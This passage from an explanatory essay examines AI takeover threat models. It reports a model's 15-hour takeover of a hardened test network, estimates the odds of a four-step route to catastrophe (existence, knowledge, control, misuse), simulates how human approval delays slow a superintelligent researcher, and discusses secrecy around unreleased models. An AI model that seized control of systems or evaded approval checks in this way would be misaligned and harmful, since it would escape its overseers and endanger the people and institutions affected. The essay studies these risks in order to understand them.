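For Luuk, the two most important bottlenecks are physical experiments and access to dangerous equipment. A system that has to invent new biotechnology must wait for cells to grow and instruments to produce results, while one that only needs to break into computers can make thousands of attempts in that time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours to take over the hardened test network, so hacking already looks fast when nobody is defending the network.

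If each of the four uncertain steps (the system exists, gets the knowledge, gets control and misuses it) had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 41 percent. Multiplying the chances this way probably understates the probability, because a system clever enough to pass one step is more likely to pass the others. Luuk also says that this chain would be enough to cause a fast catastrophe, but that one could happen in other ways.

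Luuk tested the argument with a simulation. A simulated researcher chooses ideas to test, and its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best one instead of choosing at random. This probability is 0.1 for the ordinary researcher and 0.9 for the superintelligent one. If half of all ideas are useful, random choices often succeed, and the superintelligent researcher finds useful ideas only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, it finds them about eight times as fast, and with these probabilities the ratio can never exceed nine.

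In the digital version of the simulation, the superintelligence finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary researcher. Adding approval delays at ten important points cut this advantage to 2.8 times. The superintelligence wasted little time on bad ideas, so the delays made up a much larger share of its total time than of the ordinary researcher's. In the physical version, each test took a hundred times longer, and even a researcher that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

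Luuk acknowledges that these numbers illustrate the argument but don't measure any real AI system. The limit of nine comes from treating intelligence as a probability, which can't go above 1, and giving the ordinary researcher 0.1. A real superintelligence might also design more informative experiments or run many at once. The more reliable conclusion is that a fast mind loses the most from a compulsory wait, for the same reason that a manager's ten-minute approval takes up nearly all of a fast system's time.

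### What outsiders can't see

Secrecy can make a steady trend look like a jump. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. The story draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. Some employees want to keep future frontier models internal, and others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By Mills's account, the internal models still don't far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

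Suppose a company's best model gains 14 points a year on the Epoch index. If the company releases a model every two months, outsiders see steps of two or three points. If it releases nothing for 18 months, the next release is a single step of 21 points, about four times Fable 5.2's record margin. Under AI Impacts' formula, this is not a discontinuity. But a bank defending its network would have had no chance to practise against the unreleased models in between.

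Keeping a model private also makes it harder to copy, since rivals can't train on its answers, though they may still steal it. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would prevent anyone from getting far ahead and let institutions learn from each generation. But if the strongest models stay inside two or three companies, those companies can use them for months before anyone else has to adapt. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company is also responsible for its own use of models.

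Even people inside the two companies may not see a smooth trend. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both, though steady progress can also shock people who expected less, as it did most of the forecasters in Todd's review.
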